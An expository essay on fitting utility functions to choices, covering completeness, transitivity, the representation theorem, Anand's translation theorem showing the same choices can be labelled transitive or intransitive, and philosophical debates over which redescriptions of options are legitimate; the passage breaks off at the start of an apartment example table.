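# Fitting utility functions to choices when the same choices can be described as transitive or intransitive

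## Choices, preferences and when a utility function exists

A utility function assigns a number to each option in a set, so that the preferred option of any two has the higher number. Economists and psychologists fit utility functions to people's choices, and AI researchers now fit them to language models' answers. They do this partly because a utility function summarizes many comparisons in a few numbers. With ten options, for example, ten numbers replace forty-five pairwise comparisons. But some sets of choices have no utility function, even when there are only three options.

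Suppose a diner is offered two dishes at a time and chooses a burrito over pasta, pasta over sushi, and sushi over a burrito. If she prefers what she chooses, a utility function u for these choices would need u(burrito) > u(pasta), u(pasta) > u(sushi) and u(sushi) > u(burrito). The first two inequalities imply u(burrito) > u(sushi), which contradicts the third, so no method of fitting can find a utility function that satisfies all three. Border (2012), in *Introductory Notes on Preference and Rational Choice*, uses the same pattern, with letters for dishes, to distinguish choices that follow a consistent ranking from choices that do not.

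### The terms

An *option* is something a person can choose, and a *menu* is the set of options offered together. A *pairwise choice* has a menu of two options. A *preference relation* is the set of all of one person's comparisons of the form "x is at least as good as y", written x ≽ y. The person strictly prefers x to y if x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not. If both hold, the person is indifferent between them, and a utility function gives them the same number.

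A preference relation is *complete* if, for every two options, the person finds at least one of them as good as the other. This condition is stronger than it looks because it rules out having no view, which is different from being indifferent. Border's example is that he may have no feeling that relates a holiday in Cork to one in Ayr. *Preferences* (2006), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a harder case, in which a person cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda.

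Pairwise choice data tend to hide this. The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Theory of Choice* derive the preference relation from choices by counting x as at least as good as y whenever the person chooses x from the menu {x, y}. Requiring someone to pick from every pair therefore makes the derived relation complete, even if she has no view on how Cork and Ayr compare.

*Transitivity* means that if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z. Strict preference is then transitive too, so a diner who strictly prefers curry to ramen and ramen to dumplings also strictly prefers curry to dumplings. A *cycle* is a chain of preferences that returns to its start, like the diner's. If a person has chosen from every pair and is never indifferent, her preferences are transitive exactly when they contain no cycles. Suppose she prefers A to B and B to C but does not prefer A to C. Since she chose from that last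 pair too, she must prefer C to A, which completes a cycle of three options.

Few studies can ask about every pair, since 500 options already make 124,750 pairs. When pairs are missing, the relation is incomplete, and checking triples is no longer enough because it can miss cycles that run through more options. A theorem that Edward Szpilrajn published in 1930, and that Border proves in an appendix, implies that strict preferences without any cycle can always be extended to a complete and transitive relation, even when pairs are missing. There are usually several ways to extend them. If the only recorded choices are A over B and C over D, a ranking can place A above or below C, so the numbers that a fitted function gives to A and C depend on something other than the choices.

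Transitivity can also fail without a cycle of strict preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each later one with one more grain than the cup before it. A drinker who cannot taste a single grain is indifferent between any two neighbouring cups but prefers the first cup to the last. No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would have to give neighbouring cups equal numbers, and therefore give all the cups the same number.

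Small differences of this kind can add up to a full cycle of strict preferences. In an example the encyclopedia takes from George Schumm, a buyer compares three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 because its red ball is noticeably nicer and the other colours seem equal to her. In the same way, she prefers box 2 to box 3 for its green ball alone, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball alone. She has a good reason for each choice, but no utility function fits all three.

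### The representation theorem

For finitely many options, completeness and transitivity are all that a utility function needs. The Columbia University lecture notes *Choice, Preferences and Utility* give the theorem in this form: a preference relation on a finite set has a utility function if and only if it is complete and transitive. In symbols, a utility function is a function u with

x ≽ y if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y), for all options x and y.

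If a utility function represents a preference relation, the relation must be complete and transitive, because it matches the order of the numbers the function assigns. Of any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other, and "at least as large as" is transitive.

For the other direction, let u(x) be the number of options that x is at least as good as, counting x itself. If x ≽ y, then by transitivity x is at least as good as everything that y is at least as good as, so u(x) ≥ u(y). If the person strictly prefers x to y, then u(x) > u(y), because x is counted in u(x) but not in u(y). Conversely, if u(x) ≥ u(y), then x ≽ y. Otherwise, by completeness, the person would strictly prefer y to x, and u(y) would be larger than u(x). So u is a utility function.

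A diner who prefers the burrito to pasta, pasta to sushi, and the burrito to sushi gets the counts 3, 2 and 1. For the diner with the cycle, each dish is at least as good as itself and exactly one other, so the counts are 2, 2 and 2. Equal counts imply that she is indifferent among the dishes, although she made three definite choices. A computer program can therefore return numbers as utilities even when no utility function exists.

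Voorneveld and Weibull (2016), in *An Elementary Proof That Well-Behaved Utility Functions Exist*, build a more general proof on the same idea. A better option has a larger set of options below it, so any sensible measure of that set's size can serve as a utility. They give each option a positive weight and define an option's utility as the total weight of everything no better than it. If the weights are all equal, this amounts to counting those options. Weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on keep the sum finite even when the list of options is infinite.

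The theorem can fail when there are infinitely many options. Border gives the standard counterexample, a person who compares points on a plane by their first coordinate and looks at the second only to break ties. Her preferences are complete and transitive, but no utility function represents them, because there are too many distinct levels to fit on the number line in order. This problem does not arise when the options can be listed.

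Preferences can have a utility function without being sensible. Border imagines someone with a great fear of odd numbers, who prefers $2 to $1,001 and $1,001 to $1. Utilities of 3 for $2, 2 for $1,001 and 1 for $1 represent these preferences.

### What the numbers mean

Voorneveld and Weibull's weights are arbitrary, so the resulting utilities contain little information. If the burrito has a weight of 97 and the other two dishes have a weight of 1 each, the consistent diner's utilities are 99, 2 and 1 instead of 3, 2 and 1. Both sets of numbers fit her choices perfectly, as does any other set in the same order.

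Economists call a utility function of this kind *ordinal*. The choices determine it only up to an increasing transformation, meaning any change to the numbers that keeps their order, so claims about gaps, ratios or averages of ordinal utilities are meaningless. The burrito's utility exceeds the pasta's by 1 in one version and by 97 in the other, and both versions fit the diner's choices equally well.

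Nineteenth-century economists used "utility" to mean pleasure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Vilfredo Pareto argued in the early twentieth century that social scientists should rely only on how people rank options, since nobody could measure pleasure accurately. Preference then became the basic notion, and utility became a way to represent it with numbers.

A *cardinal* utility function gives meaning to the gaps between utilities. The data determine the function except for its unit and zero point, so u can be replaced only by a·u + b, for any positive a and any b. Temperature scales work the same way. The step from 29°C to 27°C is as large as the step from 43°C to 41°C, and the two steps are also equal in Fahrenheit. Knowing which of two options a person prefers is not enough to determine such a scale. That takes further data and an assumption that connects the data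 to the gaps.

The classic way to recover cardinal utilities is from choices between gambles, a method worked out by Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and later by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If the burrito has utility 1 and the sushi has utility 0, the pasta's utility can be found from the gamble between burrito and sushi that the diner finds exactly as good as pasta for certain. If that gamble gives an 80% chance of the burrito and a 20% chance of the sushi, the pasta's utility is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. If it instead gave a 30% chance of the burrito, the order of the dishes would be the same, but the pasta's utility would be 0.3, much closer to the sushi's.

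Squaring the numbers still preserves the order of the dishes, but it now changes how the pasta compares with the gamble. The pasta drops to 0.64 while the gamble stays at 0.8, so the numbers no longer represent the diner as indifferent between them. This extra precision requires assuming that she values a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

Prices can also measure gaps in utility. If the diner would pay at most $12 for the burrito, $11 for the pasta and $6 for the sushi, the gaps in dollars can represent gaps in utility, provided that each extra dollar is worth the same to her. Choice frequencies can be used too, because people do not always choose the same way when offered the same options again. Someone who chooses the burrito over the pasta 60 times in 100, and the pasta over the sushi 95 times in 100, seems to care more about the second difference.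 Measuring how much more requires a model of how frequencies depend on gaps in utility. Lotteries, prices and frequencies need not give the same relative gaps between the three dishes.

### From choices to preferences

An observer has only a record of what somebody chose and must infer the preference relation from it. The inference rests on the idea of *revealed preference*, which Border traces to two articles that Paul Samuelson published in 1938. If a person chooses x when she could have chosen y, the observer infers that she prefers x to y or is indifferent between them.

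If each of the diner's choices shows only that one dish is *at least as good as* another, then a utility function still exists, because all three dishes can get the same number and she can pick among them arbitrarily. A cycle rules out a utility function only if at least one of the preferences in it is strict. To detect indifference in the laboratory, Border suggests asking people to strike out the options they reject and treating everything left as chosen. Shoppers and voters give no such information. Choosing one option from a pair is compatible with indifference, so reading that choice as a strict preference adds an assumption.

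What a preference is, beyond the choices themselves, is still disputed. Samuelson wanted to define preferences by choices and stop referring to mental states, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have largely not gone that far. Mentalists hold that preferences are states of mind, that choices are actions, and that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. For example, a school-leaver's choice of university depends on what she wants and on what she thinks a degree will lead to. Mentalists deny that machines, plants and institutions have preferences in this sense, but they allow that the behaviour of such things may still have the form of choice. Functionalists identify preferences by the part they play in producing behaviour, whether in a human, an animal or a machine.

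The theorem requires a complete and transitive relation, whatever the relation describes. Another difference between choice and preference is a bigger problem when applying it. A choice is a single event, made at a particular time and place between the particular things available, while a preference relates types of option. The claim that the diner prefers burritos to pasta covers other burritos on other days.

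Border quotes the economist Hal Varian on using data on choices to test whether the choices are consistent with a preference, recover that preference, and forecast choices in new situations. None of this is possible unless the same options appear in more than one choice. If every option appears only once, no two choices can conflict, and no choice helps predict the next.

Border illustrates the difficulty with an example in which he eats a burrito in the cafeteria on Monday, pasta on Tuesday and sushi on Wednesday. These may be three choices from one fixed menu, in which case he may be indifferent among the dishes. Or they may be a single choice of the plan "burrito on Monday, pasta on Tuesday, and sushi on Wednesday". At the extreme, a whole life could be described as one very detailed choice, and we can infer almost nothing about preferences from a single observation. Border calls these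 deep philosophical questions and declines to debate them "now, and indeed never".

The diner's cycle depends on a decision of the same kind. She chose between two dishes on three occasions, so she was offered six plates of food. Her choices form a cycle only if the burrito offered with pasta counts as the same option as the burrito offered with sushi, and likewise for the two plates of pasta and the two plates of sushi. Textbook treatments assume this matching has already been done. The lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2015) stress that preferences do not depend on the menu, a condition that makes sense only once someone has settled which items on different menus are the same. The definitions and the theorem don't specify who decides this or on what grounds.

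## How the same choices can be described as transitive or intransitive

In 1990 the economist Paul Anand published a proof that a person's choices alone cannot show whether their preferences are transitive. Any choices that look intransitive can be redescribed as transitive, and vice versa. Anand called this the translation theorem. He argued in *The Philosophy of Intransitive Preference* (1993) that rationality does not require transitive preferences, and he stood by the theorem in a handbook chapter, *Rationality of Intransitive Preference* (2009).

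A *description* is a function d that gives a label, d(x, M), to every option x on every menu M. Options on different menus count as the same thing if they have the same label. Options on the same menu must have different labels, since otherwise the person would be choosing between a thing and itself. If she chooses x over y from menu M, the observer records that she prefers d(x, M) to d(y, M). The plain description ignores the menu, so d(x, M) = x, and a burrito has the same label on every menu.

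### Removing a cycle

Under the plain description, the first diner's three choices form a cycle. But suppose each label also names the other dish on the menu:

| Menu | Plain labels | Labels that include the menu |
|---|---|---|
| burrito, pasta | burrito over pasta | burrito-against-pasta over pasta-against-burrito |
| pasta, sushi | pasta over sushi | pasta-against-sushi over sushi-against-pasta |
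| sushi, burrito | sushi over burrito | sushi-against-burrito over burrito-against-sushi |

There are now six labels, and each occurs in only one choice. Transitivity restricts only chains, in which someone prefers one thing to a second and the second to a third. The middle label in a chain must occur in two choices, so there are no chains here and therefore no cycles.

A utility function is easy to find, since we can assign 1 to the three plates the diner took and 0 to the three she left. The same method works for any choices from menus of any size, with 1 for the chosen option on each menu and 0 for the rest. If the diner faces the same two dishes again and chooses differently, the labels also need a date, and with labels this fine, no choices can violate transitivity.

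Ordinary readings of people's choices also take account of what they compared, so the labels are less contrived than they look. In *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, Piper describes a man called Horace who selects F over G and, a moment later, G over H. Read literally, his selections put G at the bottom of his ranking and then at the top. We don't conclude that Horace has changed his mind, because we understand that he compared G with F and then with H. This reading assumes that G is the same option both times and that Horace remembers his earlier selection, neither of which we can tell from the two selections alone.

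Labels that include the menu *refine* the plain ones by splitting each dish into several options. Refining a description can remove a cycle but cannot create one. If a utility function exists before the split, the observer can give each new option the utility of the option it came from, and every chosen option will still have a higher utility than the rejected one. The other half of Anand's theorem therefore requires a different kind of relabelling.

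### Creating a cycle

Under the plain description, the consistent diner ranks the burrito first, pasta second and sushi third. Now let an observer label her options X, Y and Z as follows:

| Menu | Labels | She takes | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| burrito, pasta | burrito = X, pasta = Y | burrito | X over Y |
| pasta, sushi | pasta = Y, sushi = Z | pasta | Y over Z |
| burrito, sushi | burrito = Z, sushi = X | burrito | Z over X |

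On the third menu, the burrito is labeled Z, as the sushi was on the second, and the sushi is labeled X, as the burrito was on the first. The choices are now recorded as X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, which is a cycle, even though the diner has behaved as before.

The labels could stand for something visible, which would make calling the burrito Z seem less like cheating. Suppose the kitchen serves everything labelled X on a red plate, everything labelled Y on a blue plate and everything labelled Z on a green plate. An observer who thinks that diners choose by plate would record red over blue, blue over green and green over red. It would be silly to describe the choices by plate if the diner cares only about food, or by dish if the diner really does choose by colour.

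Relabeling the options can make as few as two choices conflict. If a diner chooses a burrito over pasta on two evenings, an observer who calls the burrito X and the pasta Y on the first evening, then swaps the labels on the second, records X over Y and then Y over X. A single choice can't conflict with itself, so the theorem needs at least two.

### Jane and the cheesecake

These constructions work even if the labels have nothing to do with what the person wants, but people usually redescribe a choice because they see a reason to. In one version of a joke often credited to the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, a waiter at a teahouse offers a decision theorist called Jane apple tart, blueberry muffin or cheesecake. She asks for the tart. A few minutes later the waiter returns to say there is also lemon pie, and Jane says that in that case she'll have the cheesecake.

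Jane's first answer implies that she prefers the tart to the cheesecake, and her second implies the opposite, so no ranking of the four cakes fits both. Her answers violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that a new option should not change how a person ranks two existing ones. Collins points out in *Rationality* that this condition is useful because it lets an analyst study a choice between two options without knowing the full menu.

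But suppose Jane knows that whenever the teahouse introduces a new cake, it drops its oldest one the next day. The cheesecake is the oldest, so when she hears about the lemon pie, she realizes this is her last chance to have the cheesecake. She turned down ordinary cheesecake and then ordered cheesecake-for-the-last-time. If these are different options, her two answers are consistent, because she can rank cheesecake-for-the-last-time first, then the tart, then the muffin, and then ordinary cheesecake.

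The same information can also make a consistent choice inconsistent. Suppose Jane had kept the tart. Under the plain description, that choice would be consistent. But if she prefers a last cheesecake to a tart, and knows that this cheesecake is the last, keeping the tart goes against her ranking. An observer could tell this only with evidence of Jane's preferences other than her choices. From the choices alone, the observer would conclude that she prefers the tart even to a last cheesecake.

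Anand objected to choosing an option's label after the person has chosen. An observer who knows what Jane ordered and can decide what counts as an option can describe her order as either violating or satisfying transitivity. Anand also considered the proposal that a label should include whatever matters to the person. If Jane switched cakes because she enjoys confounding decision theorists, the label would then include her enjoyment, and nothing she ordered could ever count against transitivity. He thought decision theorists had two incompatible aims, to say something definite about behaviour and to avoid judging individual cases. One reply is to allow a new label only when it reflects the person's actual reasons.

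### What the theorem proves

The theorem proves that transitivity alone rules out no choices if the observer is free to choose how to describe them. It can rule out many if the observer has to fix the labels before seeing what people choose.

With three dishes and one choice from each pair, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible sets of choices. Under plain labels, six of these are transitive and two are cycles, one in each direction. With ten dishes, there are 45 pairs and 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, possible sets of choices. Under plain labels, only 3,628,800 of these are transitive, one for each way of ranking the dishes, or about one in 9.7 million. Someone who chose at random would almost certainly violate transitivity. If the labels include the menu, all 35 trillion sets are transitive.

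The theorem shows that a description by plate colour exists, but it doesn't show that every description is equally good. Plate colour may be a very poor way to describe the choices of someone who wants dinner. The theorem also doesn't show that rational people may have intransitive preferences. A defender of transitivity can accept the theorem and insist on the right labels, so Anand needs other arguments for that broader conclusion. *What to make of intransitive preferences?* (Veit, 2024) reviews three defences of transitivity that Anand rejected.

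The philosopher John Broome, among others, has defended transitivity as a matter of logical consistency. Anand replied that intransitive preferences are contradictory only if a preference between two options has to stay the same when other options are added or removed. Without that assumption, "burrito over pasta", "pasta over sushi" and "sushi over burrito" are statements about three different menus, and all three can be true.

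Another philosopher, Donald Davidson, compared "preferred to" with "longer than". Numbers couldn't measure length if length weren't transitive, so we interpret "longer than" in a way that makes it transitive. Davidson thought we should do the same for preference. Anand compared preferences with matches between sports teams. The top team in a league may lose to a lower-ranked team that happens to have the right players to beat it, and nobody finds this paradoxical. Veit regards both comparisons as metaphors. Anand's shows that we don't have to accept Davidson's, but it gives no reason to think preferences are more like matches than like lengths.

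The best-known defence is the *money pump*. Suppose the diner with the cycle has a plate of pasta. A merchant offers her a burrito for the pasta and one cent, then sushi for the burrito and a cent, then pasta for the sushi and a cent. She accepts each trade because she prefers the dish he offers. She ends up with her pasta again but three cents poorer, and the merchant can start over. Veit mentions the objection that this argument requires her preferences to stay the same throughout, which rationality doesn't seem to demand.

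The diner makes the same trades and loses the same money however the dishes are labelled. The labels only affect whether the trades were a mistake. Under plain labels, she has paid three cents to end up where she started. If the labels include the menu, she started with pasta offered against a burrito and ended with pasta offered against sushi, and her choices are consistent with the second being worth three cents more to her. This defence of her trades is only as plausible as the claim that she cares which dish her pasta was offered against.

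### The price of including the menu

Including the menu in every label makes cycles impossible, but it also leaves the ranking with almost no content. Six labels can be put in 6! = 720 strict orders. Each of the diner's three choices requires one label to come above another. The choices concern separate pairs of labels, so each one halves the number of possible orders, leaving 720 / 8 = 90 whatever she chooses. With plain labels, the consistent diner's choices leave only one of the six possible orders.

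The 90 orders agree only on the three choices the diner has already made. Suppose the kitchen now offers all three dishes at once. The consistent diner's plain ranking predicts that she will take the burrito. If the labels include the menu, all three options are new, such as burrito-against-pasta-and-sushi, and the old ranking doesn't contain them. It predicts only that she will repeat her choices if the same pairs come up again, and if the labels also include the date, it doesn't predict even that.

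The refined ranking also contains comparisons that no pairwise choice could reveal. Its six labels form fifteen pairs, but only three of these can be menus. For example, nobody can ask the diner to choose between burrito-against-pasta and burrito-against-sushi, because the alternative to each burrito would be another burrito. Nobody can offer her burrito-against-pasta and sushi-against-pasta together either, because the alternative to the burrito would be sushi, not pasta. A complete ranking has to settle the twelve comparisons that can't be menus too. A mentalist, who takes preferences to be states of mind, might still hold that the diner has a view on them.

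The problem gets worse as the list gets longer. With ten dishes, a utility function over labels that include the menu needs 90 numbers instead of ten, twice the number of choices it is supposed to summarize. *Economics without Preferences* (2025) similarly criticizes behavioural economics, arguing that a single set of preferences that explains all of a person's choices over time has predictive power, whereas a theory with a separate preference for every decision risks being unfalsifiable.

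### Scoring pairs instead of options

Another response is to keep the burrito as a single option but assign numbers to pairs of options instead of to each option. The number φ(x, y) represents how strongly a person favours x over y. She prefers x if φ(x, y) is positive, prefers y if it is negative, and is indifferent if it is zero. The function must be *skew-symmetric*, meaning that swapping the options reverses the sign, so φ(y, x) = −φ(x, y).

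An ordinary utility function is a special case, with φ(x, y) = u(x) − u(y). Differences of this kind add up along a chain:

φ(x, z) = φ(x, y) + φ(y, z).

If both numbers on the right are positive, the number on the left is positive too, so the preferences are transitive. When the numbers for pairs don't add up like this, the preferences can form cycles.

Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, gives an example in which this happens for understandable reasons. Fred can buy a slice of pizza for $2, a plate of spaghetti for $4 or a saltimbocca, which is a veal dish, for $6. A difference of $2 hardly matters to him, so he prefers the spaghetti to the pizza and the saltimbocca to the spaghetti. But a difference of $4 does matter to him, and he isn't so fond of saltimbocca, so he prefers the pizza to the saltimbocca. For each comparison, Baumann adds an advantage in taste to an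 advantage in money:

| Comparison | Taste | Money | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| spaghetti over pizza | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| saltimbocca over spaghetti | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| pizza over saltimbocca | −0.6 | +0.799 | +0.199 |

All three totals are positive, so Fred's preferences form a cycle. The numbers for taste add up, since two steps of 0.3 make 0.6, but the numbers for money don't. Two steps of $2 subtract 0.002 in all, while a single step of $4 subtracts 0.799.

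Baumann concludes that Fred is not irrational, because whichever lunch he considers, there is another he likes better, and he can't be required to do the impossible. Baumann still thinks transitivity is required when only one thing matters, such as the taste of some fruit. A cycle like Fred's is possible with these numbers. Whether it is rational depends on whether it makes sense for one gap of $4 to count about 400 times as much as two gaps of $2, and a critic could say that this weighting is Fred's mistake.

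Regret theory applies functions of pairs to gambles. David Bell published a version in 1982, as did Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden. In their theory, a person compares what she wins with what she would have won from the gamble she turned down, and large regrets weigh disproportionately. Suppose someone draws a ball that is equally likely to be red, white or blue, and there are three gambles on its colour:

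| Gamble | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | $20 | $30 |
| B | $20 | $30 | $10 |
| C | $30 | $10 | $20 |

Each gamble offers the same prizes with the same chances, so anyone who looks only at prizes and chances will be indifferent among them. A person who instead compares the gambles color by color, counting a $10 gap as 1 and a $20 gap as 4, will prefer A to B. Gamble A is $10 behind B if the ball is red, $10 behind if it is white and $20 ahead if it is blue, which gives −1 − 1 + 4 = 2. The same calculation leads her to prefer B to C and C to A.

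Peter Fishburn, a decision theorist, also published a theory of this kind in 1982. It starts with a value of φ for every pair of prizes and averages them to compare gambles. If gamble p gives prize xᵢ with probability pᵢ and gamble q gives prize xⱼ with probability qⱼ, then

φ(p, q) = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ qⱼ φ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

As Baumann notes, this function is linear in each of the two gambles separately, which is why Fishburn called it bilinear. Averaging can also produce an option that is at least as good as everything in a cycle. If the totals in Fred's table are the values of φ, then a lottery with a 37.5% chance of pizza, a 25% chance of spaghetti and a 37.5% chance of saltimbocca ties with each of the three lunches, apart from a tiny rounding error. So although Fred prefers some other lunch to each of the three, he prefers none of the three to the lottery.

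For pairwise choices, a function of pairs, φ, contains the same information as a utility function over labels that include the menu. φ(burrito, pasta) is the utility of burrito-against-pasta minus the utility of pasta-against-burrito. To convert back, the utility of burrito-against-pasta can be set to half of φ(burrito, pasta), and the utility of pasta-against-burrito to half of φ(pasta, burrito). The same choices with the same numbers attached are therefore intransitive when described with φ and transitive when the labels include the menu.

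The notation with pairs has the advantage of leaving out comparisons nobody could face, such as comparing burrito-against-pasta with burrito-against-sushi. On its own, however, it can also fit any set of pairwise choices, because φ can be set to 1 in favour of whatever the person chose. Regret theory rules out some choices only because it applies the same rule for weighing gaps to every gamble. If someone weighs gaps as in the example, the theory rules out choosing B over A.

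### Does the menu belong in the utility function?

Participants in an online forum argued about whether a utility function can represent circular preferences. One said it can, and gave the example of someone who would rather be in Alaska when she is in Boston, in Boston when she is in California, and in California when she is in Alaska. She may waste time driving in circles, but a utility function can represent her preferences if its inputs include her current location. Critics replied that no three numbers satisfy a > b, b > c and c > a, and that wanting to be in Alaska while in Boston is different from preferring Alaska to Boston wherever one is.

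In another example, a traveller is in Alaska. If she can stay or go to Boston, she stays. If she can stay or go to California, she goes to California. If she has to leave for one or the other, she picks Boston. She is in Alaska all three times, so adding her current location to the labels doesn't split any of the options, and the cycle remains. The defender of utility functions then added the menu of available options to the function's inputs, which removes this cycle and every other cycle. A third participant gave the extreme case, a function that assigns 1 to doing whatever the agent's decision procedure dictates and 0 to doing anything else. Every agent has such a function, so we learn nothing about a particular agent from knowing that it has one.

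One of the critics first objected that using menus as inputs to a utility function departs from the standard definition, since a utility function is meant to describe preferences without mentioning a particular menu. He later accepted menus as inputs and decided that the usual meaning of "transitive" excludes them instead, because it concerns preferences between plain options. That seems right. The representation theorem applies to any finite set of options, so a function that takes menus as inputs is still a utility function, but it represents a different preference relation. The traveller's preferences between Alaska, Boston and California remain cyclic, even though her preferences between refined options such as Alaska-when-the-alternative-is-Boston are not.

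The participants also treated whether a utility function exists and whether the traveller is irrational as separate questions. Those who call her irrational can admit that a longer description makes her preferences transitive, but they object that it adds something she has no reason to care about. Whether they are right depends on the case. A traveller might reasonably want to stay in Alaska rather than go to Boston if an old friend in Boston would take her visit as a promise to move back, but it is hard to see why the mere absence of California from her options should matter to her.

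## Which differences between options may count

John Broome, who defends transitivity, invented a character called Maurice to ask which redescriptions of an option are legitimate. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But when the choice is between mountaineering and home, he goes mountaineering, because he thinks only a coward would stay at home. Choosing Rome over the mountains doesn't seem cowardly to him, because visiting Rome is cultured.

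Under the plain description, Maurice's preferences form a cycle. His explanation suggests splitting home into two options: home-in-peace, which he gets when the alternative is Rome, and home-as-a-coward, which he gets when the alternative is mountaineering. He then ranks home-in-peace first, followed by Rome, mountaineering and home-as-a-coward, so there is no cycle. This seems fair, because the difference between the two home options matters to him.

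*Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) compares Maurice with an investor called Herb, whose only objective is a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. He likes the idea of buying Fiat when the alternative is Renault but hates it when the alternative is Volkswagen. Splitting Fiat into Fiat-against-Renault and Fiat-against-Volkswagen removes Herb's cycle, just as splitting home removed Maurice's, yet Herb seems confused. A good limit on redescription would allow Maurice's split but not Herb's.

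### Broome's argument

Broome argued against a view of rationality that goes back to David Hume. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), he defined a Humean as someone who believes that no preference is irrational on its own, not even preferring the destruction of the world to the scratching of a finger. An extreme Humean believes that no combination of preferences is irrational either, but a moderate Humean believes that some are. Examples include a cycle of preferences, or preferring to do action B while caring only about results and preferring the result of action A.

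Broome argued that the moderate position is unstable. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, reconstructs the argument in steps, which come to this:

1. Rational preferences are transitive.
2. Maurice's preferences seem rational, so his two ways of staying at home must be different options.
3. If people may split options however they like, every set of preferences can pass as transitive, and transitivity forbids nothing.
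4. So there must be a limit. Either some splits are illegitimate, or rationality requires people to be indifferent between some of the resulting options.
5. Either limit implies that some preferences are irrational on their own, which a Humean denies.

Broome concluded that a moderate Humean has to become an extreme one or stop being a Humean.

To limit how finely outcomes can be divided, he proposed counting two outcomes as different when some difference between them could justify a preference, and as the same otherwise. The same idea can be stated as *rational requirements of indifference*. People may then split options as finely as they like, but they must be indifferent between any two that don't differ in a way that could justify a preference.

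If the pairing is no reason to prefer one Fiat share to another, both versions bring back Herb's cycle. Under the first, Fiat is a single option, so his preferences still form a cycle. Under the second, there are two Fiat options, and Herb must be indifferent between them. But he prefers Fiat-against-Renault to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat-against-Volkswagen. Transitivity then requires him to prefer Fiat-against-Renault to Fiat-against-Volkswagen, which contradicts the required indifference.

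Broome counts a difference between outcomes only if it affects how good they are, so Maurice's case depends on whether cowardice makes staying at home worse. Filipović reads this rule as allowing Maurice to treat the two ways of staying at home as different options, provided that staying at home really would be cowardly. Mamou reads it as making them the same option. They can disagree because the rule doesn't specify whether cowardice is a good reason to distinguish them.

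The gap is easier to see in a variation on Maurice's case. Suppose he isn't worried about cowardice, but knows that if he stayed home he would watch a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after turning down real ones. Filipović argues that the rule is circular here. We can't tell whether Maurice may treat staying home after turning down the mountains as a different option from staying home otherwise without knowing whether one is better, and we can't tell that without knowing whether his feelings about the rejected alternative are a reason to distinguish them. If feeling silly counts, it is hard to say why Herb's hatred doesn't, since both are unpleasant feelings about a particular pairing. But if it doesn't count, Maurice can ask why he should ignore something that matters to him.

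One could avoid this circularity with an independent view of what makes an evening good. But that view would need to be broad, and parts of it would vary from place to place, as ideas of cowardice do. Two people with the same preferences and the same reasons might then differ in how rational they are because they live in different societies. Broome can accept this, since he doesn't think rationality is only a matter of consistency.

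### Preferences nobody can act on

The claim that free splitting leaves transitivity empty needs qualifying. Some of Maurice's refined options, like the diner's, can never be offered together. Staying at home is cowardly whenever mountaineering is available, so he can never choose between mountaineering and home-in-peace. Broome called preferences *practical* if they concern choices a person could face, and *non-practical* otherwise.

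Transitivity still restricts the non-practical preferences. Maurice prefers home-in-peace to Rome and Rome to mountaineering, so if he doesn't also prefer home-in-peace to mountaineering, his preferences are intransitive even after the split. But free splitting removes every restriction on practical preferences, and Broome thought this was damaging enough. A requirement of rationality that no choice could violate gives people little guidance in choosing.

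In 1996, the philosopher James Dreier used non-practical preferences to defend the moderate Humean. Maurice can't choose between home-in-peace and mountaineering, but he can imagine staying at home without the cowardice and ask whether he would like it better than mountaineering. If he would, his explanation holds up. If he wouldn't, or if he hadn't noticed that his choices go in a circle, his preferences are irrational. A Humean can accept this test because it doesn't rule out any preference on its own.

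Dreier's defence assumes that people can tell what their non-practical preferences are, and that the right non-practical preferences make a cycle of practical ones reasonable. Filipović accepts the first assumption but rejects the second, because Herb can have such preferences too. Herb likes Fiat when the alternative is Renault, so he may well prefer Fiat-against-Renault to Volkswagen, and also to Fiat-against-Volkswagen. These extra preferences don't explain why the pairing should matter to an investor.

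Mamou objects that the test also fails people who have good reasons. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice, but she loves skiing, and she stays at home rather than visit Rome because she gets homesick there if she could have stayed at home. She fails the test because she doesn't prefer home-in-peace to mountaineering.

Dreier could reply that the split is in the wrong place. Homesickness spoils Rome, so Mauricette should distinguish Rome-while-homesick from Rome-without-homesickness. She then ranks Rome-without-homesickness first, followed by mountaineering, home and Rome-while-homesick. She passes Dreier's test if she would prefer Rome without homesickness to home, which seems likely. Mamou anticipates that Dreier might extend his test, but thinks this would demand too much, because people would have to examine all sorts of impossible pairings before they could claim to be rational.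 This is a fair complaint about the work involved, but it doesn't show that the test gives wrong answers.

### What the person cares about

Philip Pettit, another philosopher, argued in 1991 that people's preferences between options come from their desires for properties. In Mamou's illustration, John wants to go to the cinema, but going would disappoint his mother, who wants to spend time with him, so the outing has one property that attracts him and another that puts him off. On this view, two options are the same when they share every property the person cares about. Home-in-peace and home-as-a-coward differ because only one is cowardly. Decision theory doesn't supply the list of properties, so Pettit concluded that it has to rely on our everyday understanding of why people do things. Mamou finds this last step unsupported.

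Some cycles remain even when the labels list every property of this kind. Edward, in *Transitivity of preferences and well-known counterexamples*, gives an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, who is choosing between three apartments:

| Apartment | Size | View | Commute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 m² | garden | 5 minutes |
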